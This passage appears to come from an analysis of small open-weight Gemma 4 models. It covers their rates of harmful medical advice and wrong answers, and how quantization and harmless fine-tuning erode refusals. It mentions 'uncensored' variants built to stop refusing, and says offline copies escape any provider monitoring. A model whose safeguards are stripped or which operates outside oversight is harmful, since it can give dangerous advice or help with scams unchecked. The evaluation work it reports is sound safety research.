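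| Gemma 4 E4B, original | 32.7% | 13.9% | 12.8% | 0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, rewritten | 3.2% | 27.9% | 15.7% | 1 |
| Gemma 3n E4B, original | 1.9% | 29.7% | 24.4% | 4 |
| Gemma 3n E4B, rewritten | 0.6% | 35.1% | 31.4% | 11 |

With the rewritten prompt, Gemma 4 included almost as many key facts as Gemma 3n did with the original one, but 15.7% of its answers were potentially harmful, compared with 24.4% of Gemma 3n's. Saying less therefore doesn't fully explain Gemma 4's lower harm rate. A second model reviewed the answers rated dangerous. It classified Gemma 4's single case as a false alarm and most of Gemma 3n's as real errors, such as a drug dose ten times too low, though no clinician has confirmed these classifications.

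E4B still left out more than 70% of the key facts when it had the stored guidelines, compared with 67.2% without them, so the guidelines didn't help. Ren's search usually found relevant passages, so the problem seems to be how E4B uses them. The citations are still useful because they let a nurse check the answer against the guideline.

Ren also found that the model's output deteriorated on the phone's GPU once the context passed about 5,000 tokens, a fault that short tests would miss. This happened because the software did part of the attention calculation at reduced precision. The app therefore limits the context to 4,096 tokens and uses the CPU by default.

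### False statements

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, with scores from −100 to 100. E2B scored −24 and E4B scored −20, both higher than the 31B model. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, E2B must have answered at least 24% of the questions wrongly and E4B at least 20%, and more if they got any right. A model that declined every question would score zero, which is higher than either.

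An app could run a second program to flag doubtful answers, but published rankings of such detectors are a poor guide for phone models. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared detectors on two 3-billion-parameter models and found nearly opposite rankings. A low-compute method based on wording did about as well as much more complex ones. A developer would have to test detectors on E2B itself.

### After compression or fine-tuning

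Compressing E4B's weights barely changed how often it gave harmful medical advice. Ren found such advice in 16.4% of answers at 4 bits, 15.7% at 8 bits and 15.4% at 16 bits. Compression had a larger effect on refusals in another model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), that model lost only 1.7% in accuracy on medical exam questions at 4 bits, but its rate of refusing harmful medical requests fell by 17.8%.

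Quantization can also make a model comply with fewer harmful requests, as it did for a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026). In the same paper, two small Qwen models became slightly more compliant. Google's mobile version of E2B stores many of its weights in only 2 bits, so we can't infer from results for 4-bit models how well it refuses harmful requests.

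Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training examples are harmless. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on school maths problems substantially reduced the safety of Gemma 2 2B and a larger Llama model. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier studies in which 100 harmless examples severely damaged a model's safety. The Assamese version of E2B was fine-tuned on far more, 29,319 instructions. Anyone who fine-tunes E2B for an app should repeat the safety tests afterwards, in the language its users will write in.

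### What Google can't take back

A cloud provider sees every request and can look for patterns of misuse, block an account, quickly add a filter or withdraw a model. Google can't do any of this to a copy of E2B on someone's laptop. Google can publish a corrected file, but nobody has to install it, and the Apache licence doesn't let Google revoke the rights of people who comply with its terms.

Google says in the technical report that it remains committed to "monitoring downstream model usage". It can monitor public downloads, modified versions and published research, but not prompts that people run offline. Even the public activity is hard to monitor because there is so much of it. By April 2026, developers had downloaded Gemma models over 400 million times and made more than 100,000 variants, according to Google. Some variants are made to stop the model refusing requests. *Measuring Safety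 Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) cites public "uncensored" copies of the 26B and 31B models.

Google keeps more control over Gemini Nano 4, the copy that Android apps share. It can replace the model or add a filter through an update, without needing to see anyone's prompts. When an app includes its own copy, the app's developer has similar control. In both cases, a phone that stays offline keeps the old version.

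The main argument for releasing the small models anyway is that they add little dangerous capability. Even E4B is well below the median for its size class on the Intelligence Index, and someone who wanted help with a weapon could download a much stronger model. Those stronger models don't reliably refuse either. *BioTIER* (2026) tested whether 52 models refuse hazardous biology questions, and the best open-weight model scored 47.1%, far below the best closed ones.

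That argument is convincing for weapons but less so for harassment, scams and misinformation, which require fluent text more than expert knowledge. E2B can write such text almost for free on hardware that no provider can monitor.

The same independence from a provider makes the models useful in a clinic with no reliable connection, where a nurse may be unable to reach a cloud model with a lower error rate. The relevant comparison there is between E4B and searching the guidelines by hand, but Ren couldn't make it because the planned field test did not go ahead.
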